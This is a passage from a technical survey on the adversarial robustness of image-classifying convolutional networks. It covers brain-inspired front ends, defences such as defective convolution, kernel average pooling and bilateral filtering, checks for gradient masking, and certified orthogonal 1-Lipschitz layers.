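| Wavelets | Gaussian, 0.2 | 46.1 | 24.8 |
| Adversarial training | None | 58.1 | 31.5 |

V1 with neuronal noise was no more accurate under attack than guessing among ten classes. The wavelets with weak noise had similar clean accuracy and resisted the attack twice as well, but neither matched adversarial training. PGD is the better measure of robustness here because the noisy networks were more accurate under AutoAttack than under PGD, and random layers need specially adapted attacks.

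### Whether likeness to the cortex matters

The wavelet result shows that a network can gain this kind of robustness without filter values measured in monkeys or noise that imitates neurons. It doesn't rule out the relevance of V1, because Su and Kempe kept V1's general design. Their wavelets are oriented stripes under a bell-shaped window, and the transform measures their strength in much the same way as a complex cell.

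The form of the noise did matter for the V1 front end, where neuronal noise gave some protection but constant Gaussian noise gave none. This difference may be due more to the amount of noise than to its biological form, because noise with a standard deviation of 0.35 may not be equally strong relative to the signal in the two front ends.

In VOneNet's ablations, drawing the filter values uniformly instead of from the measured distributions lowered accuracy on corrupted images by 1.1 points, almost the entire gain over ResNet-50, but changed accuracy under attack by no more than the variation between runs. *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness* (2023) argues for the claim in its title, based on tests of networks with V1-like front ends on a corrupted version of TinyImageNet. The two findings are compatible if matching V1 helps with corruptions but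 not with attacks. However, a closer match does not always help with corruptions. Removing VOneNet's high-frequency filters made its front end less like V1 but raised accuracy on corrupted images by 1.9 points.

A network's ability to predict V1 responses also does not determine how robust it is. VOneNet predicts them about equally well with and without noise, but its accuracy under attack differs by 30 points between the two versions. Dapello and colleagues acknowledge that the relationship is far from resolved.

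Researchers have since imitated the visual system in other ways. *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2024) adds the processing that occurs before signals reach the cortex, and the VOneNets in its experiments have no noise generator. *Improving deep learning with prior knowledge and cognitive models* (2024), a survey, describes an ensemble of V1 front ends, each targeting a particular type of attack or corruption, and a network that learns to classify ImageNet and predict recordings from macaque V1 at the same time. The latter network leaves the convolution layer unchanged and uses brain recordings as training data, so it could help test whether similarity to V1 improves robustness without a special filter bank or added noise.

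## Attack tests of layers built to resist adversarial examples

VOneNet's random noise made it hard to tell whether an attack failed because the network was robust or because the attack searched poorly for adversarial examples. The same problem affects many layers designed specifically to resist attacks.

### How a changed layer can defeat the search

Rounding is a simple example of gradient masking. If a layer rounds its values to the nearest tenth, its gradient is zero almost everywhere. A slightly larger change can still push a value to the next tenth, but the gradient does not reflect this.

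Randomness inside a network makes its gradients unreliable. Suppose the true gradient for one pixel is 1, and the noise adds an error with a standard deviation of 3. A single computed gradient then has the correct sign only 63% of the time, so an attack that follows it moves many pixels the wrong way.

Sometimes the test itself is flawed. For any network, seven PGD steps of 1/255 can move a pixel by at most 7/255, so they cannot reach the edge of a radius of 8/255.

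Evaluators have a set of checks for these problems, usually in roughly this order:

1. **More steps and restarts.** The tester lengthens the attack and starts it from more random points until accuracy stops falling.
2. **Attacks without gradients.** These use only the network's scores or its final answers, so misleading gradients cannot stop them.
3. **Transferred examples.** The tester computes adversarial images on a second network and tries them on the defended one. The second network should resemble the first as closely as possible.
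4. **Averaging over randomness.** The attack averages many gradients at each step, a method called expectation over transformation (EoT). In the example above, averaging 25 gradients gives the correct sign 95% of the time, but averaging two gives it only 68% of the time.
5. **A smooth stand-in.** The network runs as usual, but the attack computes its gradient as if a smooth function had replaced the troublesome step. For rounding, the stand-in can simply pass each value through unchanged.
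6. **Very large radii.** With pixel values from 0 to 1, an ℓ∞ radius of 0.5 allows an attacker to turn every image into the same uniform grey. Accuracy must then fall to the level of guessing, and if it doesn't, the attack is broken.

An adaptive attack uses whichever of these methods suits the layer. RConv-MK's claimed robustness has not faced one.

### Defective convolution

Luo, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Defective Convolutional Networks*, permanently switch off a random selection of a layer's outputs. With $f$ the activation function, the layer computes

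$$z = M \odot f(w*x+b)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies value by value and $M$ is a mask of zeros and ones. The designers draw the mask before training and never change it. With a keep probability of 0.1, nine out of ten outputs are always zero. Dropout, a common training method, also sets random values to zero, but it draws a new mask at every training step and uses none at test time.

The holes are meant to break up local texture so that the network has to rely more on shape. To test this, Luo and colleagues cut ImageNet photographs into a 4×4 grid of patches and shuffled them, which destroys shapes but leaves much of the texture. On images that both networks had classified correctly before shuffling, an ordinary ResNet-18 was still right 84% of the time, compared with 57% for the defective version. When images were repainted in other styles but kept their shapes, the defective network was right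 20% of the time, compared with 15% for the ordinary one. The layer seems to reduce reliance on texture, though accuracy on the repainted images is still low.

The main robustness claim concerns transferred examples. On CIFAR-10, a defective network kept 88.4% accuracy on PGD examples that Luo and colleagues had computed on an ordinary network at 8/255. An adversarially trained network kept 86.0%. However, the result depends heavily on where the examples come from, as the tests on ResNet-18 show. Apart from the first row, the figures are the percentage of correctly classified images that stayed correct under attack:

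| Test on CIFAR-10 | Ordinary ResNet-18 | Defective, keep probability 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 95.3 | 91.8 |
| PGD at 16/255, from an ordinary ResNet-18 | 6.0 | 78.2 |
| PGD at 16/255, from another network of the target's own design | 6.0 | 36.8 |
| White-box PGD at 2/255 | 23.8 | 49.0 |
| White-box PGD at 4/255 | 3.2 | 18.9 |
| White-box PGD at 8/255 | 0.02 | 2.9 |

Without knowing the target's weights, an attacker did far better with adversarial examples made on another defective network than with examples made on an ordinary one. An attack using the target's own gradients defeated it almost completely in ten PGD steps at 8/255. This result supports the claim by Luo and colleagues that their layer does not obscure gradients. The layer appears robust mainly because the transferred examples came from a network that relies on different features.

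A further test used the boundary attack, which needs only the network's final answers. It starts from a heavily distorted image that the network misclassifies and moves it towards the original in random steps. The median perturbation it found was about 2.2 times as long for a defective network as for an ordinary one. Converted to ℓ2 length, the median rose from about 0.15 to 0.33. Both are within the usual CIFAR-10 radius of 0.5, so even an attack that doesn't use gradients fools the defective network on at least half of the images at that radius.

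Luo and colleagues argue that the white-box results are unfair because adversarial images for defective networks visibly change the shape of the object. In a study, 13 people each saw 50 pairs of adversarial images and more often judged the images made for defective networks to match the wrong label. This objection may be reasonable for tests at 16/255 or 32/255, but it can't explain why half of the images fail at 2/255, a change far too small to turn one object into another.

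Combining the layer with adversarial training raised accuracy under seven-step PGD at 8/255 from 50.0% to 51.6%. As with padding and kernel size, most of the benefit disappears when the network is trained on adversarial examples.

### k-winners-take-all

A k-winners-take-all layer keeps the $k$ largest activations and sets the rest to zero. With $k=2$, the values 5, 3, 2.9 and 1 become 5, 3, 0 and 0. Raising the third value by 0.2, to 3.1, changes the output to 5, 0, 3.1 and 0, so the second output falls by 3 and the third rises by 3.1.

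The gradient before the jump doesn't reflect it, because the third value has no effect on the output until it overtakes the second. A network with many such layers has a loss surface full of small jumps, which easily misdirect PGD's search. The jumps don't remove adversarial examples and may even create new ones, since a tiny change to the input can change which values the layer keeps.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated this layer in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. They estimated a general direction from the network's outputs at many points around the image, which smooths out sudden jumps in the output, and then followed that direction as in PGD. Running ordinary PGD for longer is not enough, because each additional step still uses a misleading gradient.

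### Kernel average pooling

Bashivan, Ibrahim and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Robust Kernel Ensembles with Kernel Average Pooling*, average each output channel with its neighbours. To give each channel neighbours, the layer arranges them in a square grid. During training, adjacent kernels receive similar gradients and gradually become similar to each other. For channels in a single row, averaging over $K$ of them gives

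$$\bar z_i=\frac1K\sum_{l} w_l*x=\Big(\frac1K\sum_{l} w_l\Big)*x$$

where $l$ runs over channel $i$ and its neighbours. Since convolution is linear, averaging the outputs is the same as averaging the kernels. The trained layer is therefore equivalent to an ordinary convolution with different weights, and any gain in robustness has to come from how the averaging changes training.

Averaging $K$ independent noisy values divides their variance by $K$, which was the original motivation for the design. But an attacker's perturbation is not independent noise, and it can shift the outputs of similar kernels in the same direction. During training, Bashivan and colleagues add Gaussian noise to the image and after every pooling step, hoping the network will also learn to resist perturbations chosen by an attacker. They turn the noise off for all attacks so that it cannot mask the gradients.

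The table shows the accuracy of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, in per cent, at an ℓ2 radius of 1.0, twice the usual limit. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that also penalises differences between the network's outputs for clean and attacked images:

| Training | Clean | PGD | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise of 0.1, no pooling | 88.4 | 9.5 | 34.6 | 7.1 |
| Noise of 0.1, kernel average pooling | 80.0 | 63.1 | 20.1 | 19.4 |
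| Noise of 0.2, kernel average pooling | 72.2 | 59.9 | 32.2 | 31.3 |
| Adversarial training | 81.0 | 38.1 | 56.0 | 36.8 |
| TRADES | 81.8 | 52.3 | 63.9 | 49.6 |

Under PGD alone, kernel average pooling appears to beat both forms of adversarial training. Its accuracy drops from 63% under PGD to 20% under Square Attack, which uses no gradients. When a gradient-free attack works better than a gradient-based one, that is a standard warning sign of gradient masking. Against the adversarially trained networks, PGD is the stronger attack, as expected when gradients are useful.

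AutoAttack probably overestimates the robustness of this network too. It includes Square Attack, a random search that is normally much weaker than a gradient attack. Adding AutoAttack's three gradient attacks to Square Attack lowers accuracy by less than one further point, so the random search could account for nearly all of the measured drop in accuracy. Under Square Attack, both pooled networks did worse than the noise-trained network without pooling, although Bashivan and colleagues write that pooling improves robustness against all the attacks.

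In another experiment, Bashivan and colleagues added Gaussian noise to images that AutoAttack had already altered, and the pooled network's accuracy rose from 21.7% to 67.3%. The adversarial examples evidently occupy small regions that random noise can easily leave. An adaptive attack that averages gradients over a neighbourhood, like the one against k-winners-take-all, might find adversarial examples in larger regions. They also tested transferred examples and radii up to 4, but they report no such averaging attack.

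On ImageNet, a ResNet-18 with four times as many kernels kept 26.7% accuracy under AutoAttack at radius 1, compared with 15.5% for an adversarially trained network of the same width. Square Attack again reduced accuracy more than PGD did. Even if the robustness is partly real, clean accuracy was only 37.4%, compared with 63.8% for the adversarially trained network. Training on CIFAR, however, took only about 14% of the computation of adversarial training.

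### A robust replacement for the weighted sum

Masks and pooling leave the weighted sum itself intact. *Robustness Reprogramming for Representation Learning* (2024) replaces it with an estimate that a few extreme terms cannot easily change. Write $t_d=a_dx_d$ for the product of weight $a_d$ and input $x_d$. The ordinary sum of $D$ such terms is also the answer to a least squares problem:

$$z_{\text{sum}}=\arg\min_z\sum_{d=1}^{D}\Big(t_d-\frac zD\Big)^2=\sum_{d=1}^{D}t_d$$

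The value of $z/D$ that minimizes the squared error across the terms is their mean, which makes $z$ their sum. Squaring gives large errors a lot of influence, so one corrupted input can change $z$ greatly. *Robustness Reprogramming for Representation Learning* therefore proposes a nonlinear way to match features that is less sensitive to corrupted terms. It also aims to preserve the network's normal features as far as possible, because earlier changes to feature matching often reduced accuracy on clean inputs.

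The standard remedy in robust statistics is to use absolute errors instead of squared ones:

$$z_{\text{robust}}=\arg\min_z\sum_{d=1}^{D}\Big|t_d-\frac zD\Big|$$

The solution is $D$ times the median of the terms. Iterative reweighting finds it through a series of weighted averages. Starting from the ordinary sum, each pass gives less weight to terms that are far from the current estimate:

$$\omega_d=\frac{1}{|t_d-z^k/D|+\eta}\qquad\qquad z^{k+1}=D\,\frac{\sum_d\omega_dt_d}{\sum_d\omega_d}$$

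Here $\eta$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

Take the five terms 1, 2, 4, 6 and 7. Their sum is 20, and five times their median is also 20. Now suppose a corrupted input raises the last term from 7 to 27. The ordinary sum doubles to 40. In the first pass, the corrupted term is 19 away from the mean of 8 and gets a weight of 1/19, while the term 6 gets a weight of 1/2. The estimate then falls towards its original value:

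| Pass | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 40.0 | 26.5 | 24.7 | 22.8 | 21.3 | 20.3 |

This protection works only when the corruption affects a minority of the terms, but an ℓ∞ attacker can change all of them slightly. If every term in the clean example rises by 1, the sum and the robust estimate both go from 20 to 25. When all the weights have the same magnitude, the worst ℓ∞ perturbation shifts every term by the same amount, so the robust estimate is no better than the sum. The idea is better suited to damaged pixels or small patches than to the standard attack at 8/255.

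The estimate can also discard a real signal. If a feature depends on one strong input, the terms might be 0, 0, 0, 0 and 20, which have a median of 0. A layer can limit this loss by blending the robust estimate with the ordinary sum, but this also restores part of each outlier's effect.

The robust layer also requires more computation. An ordinary layer can add each term to a running total and then discard it, but the robust layer has to go through all the terms again in every pass. It therefore cannot run entirely as a single large matrix multiplication, which graphics processors perform efficiently.

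The robust estimate needs careful attack tests because its gradients can be misleading. At the exact median of an odd number of terms, the gradient is zero for every term except the middle one, yet moving several of the others past the middle would change the output. The weighted sum is a natural smooth substitute for the median because it has a useful gradient for every input. A tester should also run the attack through different numbers of passes and compare the results with an attack that uses no gradients. A standard AutoAttack score alone would not be enough because the layer has an internal loop.

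### Noise and bilateral filters

Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026), in *A combination of noise and bilateral filters achieve supralinear and scalable adversarial robustness in CNNs*, defend the network by altering the image before it enters. They add Gaussian noise with a variance of 0.032, then smooth the result repeatedly with a bilateral filter. The noise is strong, with a standard deviation of about 46 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale.

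A bilateral filter replaces pixel $p$ with a weighted average of its neighbours $q$:

$$I'(p)=\frac{1}{W_p}\sum_{q}I(q)\,\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\|p-q\|^2}{2\sigma_s^2}\Big)\exp\!\Big(-\frac{|I(p)-I(q)|^2}{2\sigma_r^2}\Big)$$

where $W_p$ makes the weights add up to 1. The first exponential favours nearby pixels and the second favours pixels of similar colour. With $\sigma_r=0.05$, a difference in brightness of 0.1 reduces a neighbour's weight to 14%, and a difference of 0.3 reduces it almost to zero. The filter can therefore smooth a surface without blurring its edges.

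Stalder and colleagues argue that noise and filtering stop different attacks. Noise easily moves an image out of a thin adversarial region but not a thick one. Filtering weakens perturbations that only just cross the boundary between classes, but not those that cross it close to the original image. Their proof assumes an ideal filter that leaves clean images unchanged and shrinks every deviation, which no real filter does.

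Tests on CIFAR-10 with a small network that had no adversarial training partly support the argument. Under a ten-step adaptive PGD attack at about 8/255, accuracy was 1.0% with filtering alone, 25.5% with noise alone, and 36.5% with both. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, however, the combination (37.9%) was no better than noise alone (38.2%).

These figures come from a ten-step attack that ignores the randomness. The combination's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 36.5% under this attack to 18.9% under one that takes 50 steps and averages over the randomness. The extra steps probably account for some of this drop, because an adversarially trained network with no random parts also fell from 48.1% to 40.3% between the two attacks, and averaging makes no difference for that network.

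The more important results combine the defence with adversarial training. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent for wide residual networks (WRN) of several sizes:

| Network | Clean | AutoAttack | AutoAttack with averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 90.1 | 64.4 | – |
| WRN-28-10 with noise and filters | 90.5 | 73.1 | 70.9 |
| WRN-82-12, published result | 93.0 | 71.4 | – |
| WRN-82-12 with noise and filters | 90.1 | 74.3 | 73.0 |
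| WRN-94-16, published result | 93.7 | 73.7 | – |

Stalder and colleagues claim a gain of 0.6 points over the best earlier network, WRN-94-16, measured with the standard version of AutoAttack. When the attack averages over the added noise, their best network scores 73.0%, slightly below the 73.7% of WRN-94-16, which has no added noise and so needs no averaging. The defence still looks useful because it reaches nearly the same accuracy with about 35% of the training computation. The smaller network has a much larger advantage, 6.5 points even with averaging.

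They also computed adversarial images using a smooth stand-in for the defence, which keeps the filters but omits the noise. This stand-in only approximates the defence. They argue that because the noise averages to zero, the filtered clean image is the defence's average output. That would be true of a linear filter, but a bilateral filter is nonlinear, so the average of many filtered noisy images can differ from the filtered clean image. The attack also ran for at most ten steps.

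Under other attacks, the defence's advantage grew at radii above 8/255, but under the stand-in attack this extra advantage disappeared. Stalder and colleagues suspect that the bilateral filter masks gradients, and that part of the advantage at large radii is therefore not real. At the standard radius, the defence still improved accuracy by at least 5.5 points under every attack in these tests. The averaging version of PGD used only two gradients per step, so the most obvious next check is to repeat the test with many more gradients.

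### Computing faults from undervolted chips

Noise can also come from the hardware. In *Faults That Fortify*, Omidi, Tahmasivand and colleagues (2026) train networks on a graphics processor running below its normal voltage, which makes some transistors switch too slowly and causes occasional arithmetic errors. Nearly all of these errors affect the less significant digits of a number, so training still works. The convolution layer does not change, and the finished network runs at normal voltage without random faults.

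Omidi and colleagues trained three small networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with and without adversarial training. They lowered the voltage from 1.031 V to between 0.806 V and 0.837 V, which reduced power by 34% to 39%. In every comparison, the network trained at low voltage was more accurate under PGD attack than its counterpart. The improvement was smaller for MobileNetV3, the deepest of the three, which is discouraging for larger networks.

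Omidi and colleagues ran PGD for 100 steps and increased the radius until accuracy approached zero, so the test passes the check for large radii. The attack didn't need averaging because the deployed network has no randomness. But PGD was the only attack, and training with faults could make the network more confident, which can weaken PGD without adding robustness. AutoAttack would help to test this.

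The cause of the improvement is also uncertain. The paired runs used matching random seeds and initial weights, but tiny arithmetic differences early in training can still lead to a noticeably different network. Chance is a less likely explanation because the results were consistently in the same direction, but Omidi and colleagues report no repeated runs with new seeds. They also include no comparison with a network trained with software noise of the same size, which would show whether hardware faults offer any benefit beyond lower power consumption.

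## Proven guarantees from convolutions that cannot amplify a perturbation

A certificate proves that no perturbation up to a stated size can change a network's prediction. Attack tests cannot prove this, because a stronger attack might succeed. If no layer of a network can amplify a perturbation, simple arithmetic on the network's scores gives a certificate. Researchers build such networks from convolutions with a spectral norm of at most 1 and activations with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. By the product bound, the whole network then also has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, which makes it 1-Lipschitz.

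### From a score gap to a safe radius

Suppose a 1-Lipschitz network scores an image 0.62 for cat, 0.35 for dog and less for every other class. A perturbation of Euclidean length $r$ changes the list of scores by some vector $\Delta$ whose length is at most $r$. The gap between cat and dog can then shrink by at most

$$|\Delta_{\text{cat}}-\Delta_{\text{dog}}|\;\le\;\sqrt2\,\|\Delta\|_2\;\le\;\sqrt2\,r$$

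The factor √2 comes from the attacker's best strategy, which is to lower the cat score by $r/\sqrt2$ and raise the dog score by the same amount. The answer therefore cannot change as long as $\sqrt2\,r$ is smaller than the gap $M$ between the top two scores:

$$\text{safe radius}=\frac{M}{\sqrt2}$$

For a network with Lipschitz constant $L$ and gap $M$, the safe radius is $M/(\sqrt2\,L)$. In the example, $M = 0.27$ and $L = 1$, so the safe radius is 0.19, or about 49/255.

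Most papers on 1-Lipschitz networks report certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 (0.141). Certifying an image at this radius requires a gap of √2 × 0.141, or about 0.20. A radius of 72/255 requires a gap of 0.40, so the cat image is certified at 36/255 but not at 72/255.

This calculation needs only the scores from one ordinary run of the network. Randomised smoothing, the main rival method, classifies thousands of noisy copies of each image and takes the majority vote, and its guarantee holds only with high probability.

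A large gap between the top two scores proves little if the Lipschitz constant is unknown or large. For a plain chain of 30 layers, the product bound is about 870 billion, so even a gap of 10 would certify a radius of less than one hundred-billionth.

### Why a small norm is not enough

The simplest way to give a convolution a spectral norm of 1 is to divide the kernel by the convolution's current spectral norm. For the Laplacian kernel, this means dividing by 8. The checkerboard pattern then passes at full strength, but stripes one pixel wide pass at half strength and a constant image does not pass at all. Ten such layers in a row would reduce the stripes to less than a thousandth of their original strength. Score gaps shrink along with the signal, so the certificates would be valid but would cover only very small perturbations.

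An orthogonal convolution avoids this loss because all its singular values equal 1. When its input and output are the same size, it preserves the length of every input.

Making the rows of kernel weights for each output channel perpendicular, with length 1, does not make the convolution orthogonal. For a single channel, a 3×3 kernel with every weight equal to 1/3 meets this condition, since 9 × (1/3)² = 1. But it multiplies a constant image by 9 × 1/3 = 3, because each pixel contributes to nine overlapping windows. Dividing the kernel by 3 gives the convolution a norm of 1 but produces the averaging filter, which reduces a checkerboard to a ninth of its strength.

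With a stride of 3, the windows don't overlap, and the original kernel cannot lengthen any input. Boissin, Mamalet and colleagues (2025) prove more generally, in *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures*, that orthogonalising the reshaped kernel gives an orthogonal convolution when the kernel's width equals the stride.

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) states that a single-channel convolution with stride 1 and circular padding is orthogonal, meaning it preserves the length of its input, only if its kernel has exactly one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution can only shift the image and perhaps reverse its sign.

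To preserve length, a kernel must have zero correlation with every shifted copy of itself. A one-dimensional kernel with two or more non-zero weights fails this condition, because a copy can be shifted until only the first and last of those weights overlap, and their product is not zero. This argument requires a kernel narrower than about half the image, a condition missing from the published theorem. On a row of three pixels, for example, the kernel (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3) preserves length despite having three non-zero weights. The theorem does hold for 3×3 kernels on ordinary images, so an orthogonal layer can only learn useful spatial patterns by combining channels.

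### One orthogonal convolution in full

Block convolution orthogonal parameterisation (BCOP), introduced in 2019, builds orthogonal kernels from small blocks that combine channels and neighbouring positions. Take two channels $a$ and $b$ along a row of four positions, with the last position next to the first. At each position, split the two values into their mean $m=(a+b)/2$ and half their difference $d=(a-b)/2$. Leave the means in place, move the half-differences one position to the left, and recombine them as $m+d$ and $m-d$:

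| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input $(a,b)$ | (5, 1) | (2, 2) | (0, 4) | (3, 1) |
| Mean $m$ | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Half-difference $d$ | 2 | 0 | −2 | 1 |
| Shifted $d$ | 0 | −2 | 1 | 2 |
| Output $(m+d,\,m-d)$ | (3, 3) | (0, 4) | (3, 1) | (4, 0) |

The squared input values add up to 60, and so do the squared output values. The mean and difference parts are perpendicular, so shifting one of them cannot change the total length.

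This operation is a genuine convolution with a kernel two positions wide. With $x_i$ the pair of values at position $i$, it computes

$$y_i=Nx_i+(I-N)x_{i+1}\qquad\qquad N=\tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The matrix $N$ extracts the mean part and $I-N$ the difference part. With more channels, BCOP learns which combinations of channels stay in place and which move. $N$ can be any matrix that satisfies $N=N^2=N^\top$.

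A 3×3 kernel combines two horizontal blocks, two vertical blocks and one orthogonal 1×1 convolution. Applying them in sequence preserves length at each step, so the combined kernel is orthogonal too. After training, the network can store this kernel and run it as an ordinary convolution. BCOP cannot produce every orthogonal convolution because it has too few free parameters.

### Other ways to control the layer

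Parseval networks, from 2017, only encourage orthogonality. They add a penalty to the training loss for each weight matrix $W$:

$$R(W)=\frac\beta2\,\|W^\top W-I\|_F^2$$

Here $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries. Brau and colleagues point out that with the right step size, gradient descent on this penalty is the same as Björck–Bowie iteration, a standard orthogonalisation method. Each step replaces a singular value $\sigma$ with $\sigma\big(1+\tfrac12(1-\sigma^2)\big)$. Over four steps, a singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, 0.87, 0.975 and then 0.999. But the classification loss also changes the weights during training and can pull them away from orthogonality, so a Parseval network has no strict bound.

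Newer methods build the constraint into the layer, so that it is 1-Lipschitz for any values of its trainable parameters. Several use the Fourier transform, which splits a circular convolution into one small matrix per frequency. If each matrix is orthogonal, the whole convolution is too.

The Cayley layer, from 2021, makes each one orthogonal with the formula

$$Q=(I-A)(I+A)^{-1}$$

where $A$ is skew-symmetric, meaning that $A^\top=-A$. (Away from the lowest frequency the matrices are generally complex, and the transpose includes complex conjugation.) For two channels with off-diagonal entries 0.5 and −0.5 in $A$, the result is a rotation:

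$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0&0.5\\-0.5&0\end{pmatrix}\qquad\Rightarrow\qquad Q=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&-0.8\\0.8&0.6\end{pmatrix}$$

Layer-wise orthogonal training (LOT) also works at each frequency, but it orthogonalises an unconstrained matrix $V$ as $V(V^\top V)^{-1/2}$ and approximates the inverse square root by Newton's method. Both layers need a compute-heavy matrix calculation for every frequency, so they become slow as images grow.

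The block reflector orthogonal layer (BRO) of Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, reduces this cost by using reflections:

$$W=I-2V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top$$

$W$ reverses every direction in the space spanned by the columns of $V$ and leaves the perpendicular directions unchanged. With the single column $V=(1,2)^\top$, $W$ has rows (0.6, −0.8) and (−0.8, −0.6). The matrix to invert has only as many rows as $V$ has columns, and Lai and colleagues use fewer columns than channels. The formula gives $W$ exactly, without repeated approximation. A single BRO layer can't represent most rotations, but several in sequence can.

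Skew-orthogonal convolution (SOC), from 2021, avoids the Fourier transform. It starts with a skew-symmetric kernel $K$ and adds up repeated convolutions:

$$y=x+K*x+\frac{K*K*x}{2!}+\frac{K*K*K*x}{3!}+\dots$$

The infinite series is exactly orthogonal, but the layer typically computes only five terms in training and twelve afterwards. If $K$ has a spectral norm of 1, the five-term sum scales the pattern that $K$ stretches most by 0.994 instead of 1. With twelve terms, the error is about two billionths.

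*Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks* (Prach and Lampert, 2022) replaces exact orthogonality with a simple rescaling. For a single channel, the almost-orthogonal Lipschitz (AOL) layer computes the kernel's correlation with every shifted copy of itself, adds up the absolute values, and divides the kernel by the square root of the total. For the Laplacian, the total is 20 + 4×8 + 4×2 + 4×1 = 64, so the layer divides by 8, which is exactly the spectral norm. For the one-dimensional kernel (2, 1, −1), it divides by 3.46, more than the norm of 3.18. The rescaled layer is always 1-Lipschitz, and training tends to bring it close to orthogonality.

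The convex potential layer (CPL) of Meunier, Delattre and colleagues (2021), in *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks*, includes the activation and a path that carries the input past the convolution:

$$y=x-\frac{2}{\|W\|^2}\,W^\top\mathrm{ReLU}(Wx+b)$$

With one channel, $W=1$ and $b=0$, a positive input $x$ becomes $-x$ and a negative input stays the same, so the input's size never changes. A later variant, SLL, replaces the spectral norm with the rescaling from AOL.

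Adaptive orthogonal convolution (AOC), introduced by Boissin and Mamalet's group in 2025, adds strides to BCOP. Earlier methods usually imitated a stride of 2 by rearranging each 2×2 block of pixels into one pixel with four times as many channels, which makes the orthogonalisation much slower. AOC builds a 3×3 kernel with a stride of 2 by combining a 2×2 BCOP kernel with a second 2×2 kernel, which needs only reshaping and orthogonalising because its width equals the stride. Training on ImageNet with AOC took only about 10% longer than with ordinary convolutions.

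### Replacing learned spatial kernels with shifts

LipNeXt doesn't learn spatial kernels at all. It rotates the channels at each position with a learned orthogonal matrix $R$, shifts some of the rotated channels by one pixel, and rotates back. A second orthogonal matrix $M$, an offset $b$ and an activation $\sigma$ follow:

$$z=\sigma\big(MR^\top S(R(x+p))+b\big)$$

Here $S$ is the shift and $p$ is a learned value for each position. One sixteenth of the channels move in each of the four directions, and three quarters stay in place. Shifts and orthogonal matrices preserve length, so everything before the activation does too.

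$R^\top SR$ is closely related to a BCOP block. In the two-channel example, the rotated channels are the mean and half-difference, up to a constant factor, and one of them moves. So although LipNeXt's code has no convolution layers, its spatial step is still an orthogonal convolution with a very small kernel. BCOP combines several such steps into one larger kernel before the activation, whereas LipNeXt applies the activation after every step.

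Spatial mixing is essential to the network's accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the standard version had 85.0% clean accuracy, while a version with no shifts had 62.2%. Shifting every channel gave 79.0%, and Hu and colleagues suggest that doing so removes information about where features were originally.

Whether zero or circular padding works better also depends on whether the network has learned position values. Without them, zero padding did slightly better, in line with Gavrikov and Keuper's results under attack. With them, circular padding was better by 0.4 points on clean images and 0.6 points in certified accuracy. These differences are small and no repeat runs were reported, but they fit the idea that zero padding helps partly by marking the image's borders.

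LipNeXt updates its orthogonal matrices directly during training, multiplying each by $\exp(\Delta)$ for a small skew-symmetric $\Delta$. The product stays orthogonal because the exponential of a skew-symmetric matrix is orthogonal. Other layers instead recompute an orthogonal matrix from free parameters at every step.

To save time, Hu and colleagues compute only the first few terms of the exponential's power series. For the smallest updates they use $I+\Delta+\tfrac12\Delta^2$, which can stretch a vector by up to about one part in five million. These errors could add up over thousands of steps, so they replace each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one after every pass through the training images. Without this correction, certified accuracy at 36/255 fell from 73.2% to 72.3%.

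### Activations and the rest of the network

ReLU never enlarges a perturbation, but it discards information. It turns the pair (3, −2) into (3, 0), and small changes to the second value then have no effect. Later layers in an unconstrained network can amplify what remains, but layers in a 1-Lipschitz network can't, so they can't recover the lost length.

The usual replacement, MaxMin, sorts pairs of channels. It turns (1, 4) into (4, 1) and leaves (3, −2) unchanged, so it is nonlinear but preserves length. LipNeXt takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels and leaves the rest unchanged. Absolute values on half the channels, combined with suitable rotations, can reproduce MaxMin exactly. MaxMin and LipNeXt's activation performed within about half a point of each other on CIFAR-10.

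Every other part of the network must also stay within the bound. Batch normalisation can exceed it by dividing by a small standard deviation. Adding a layer's output to its input can double a perturbation, so the two must be weighted to prevent this. Standard transformer attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

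Adding one orthogonal layer to an ordinary network gives no guarantee, because the other layers can still amplify the perturbation. Meleshin, Chistyakova and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness as Architecture*, added one to a network that rates image quality. When the layer was placed late in the network, attacks raised the predicted quality by 0.29 instead of 0.41, but running time on the test set nearly tripled. In three earlier positions, the layer helped very little or made the attacks more effective.

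### Training for a wide gap

Ordinary cross-entropy loss suits these networks poorly. With two classes, a gap of 0.20 between the class scores is enough for a certificate at 36/255, but softmax gives the correct class a probability of only 55%. The loss therefore still rewards widening gaps that are already sufficient. In this two-class case, its gradient with respect to the gap is only 1.9 times as large for an image with no gap as for one with a gap of 1.0.

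Prach and Lampert's loss subtracts a margin $m$ from the correct class's score and divides all the scores by a temperature $t$ before computing cross-entropy. With $m=0.40$ and $t=0.25$, the gradient is ten times as large for the image with no gap as for the image with a gap of 1.0, so training concentrates on images that are not yet safe.

Another approach, certificate regularisation, adds a reward for wide gaps to ordinary cross-entropy. Lai and colleagues found that this reward can dominate training, and that its gradient jumps when the network starts to classify an image correctly. They also proved that a network with limited capacity cannot give every training image a wide gap. Their logit annealing loss gradually reduces the incentive to widen a gap as it grows, which leaves more capacity for the other images.

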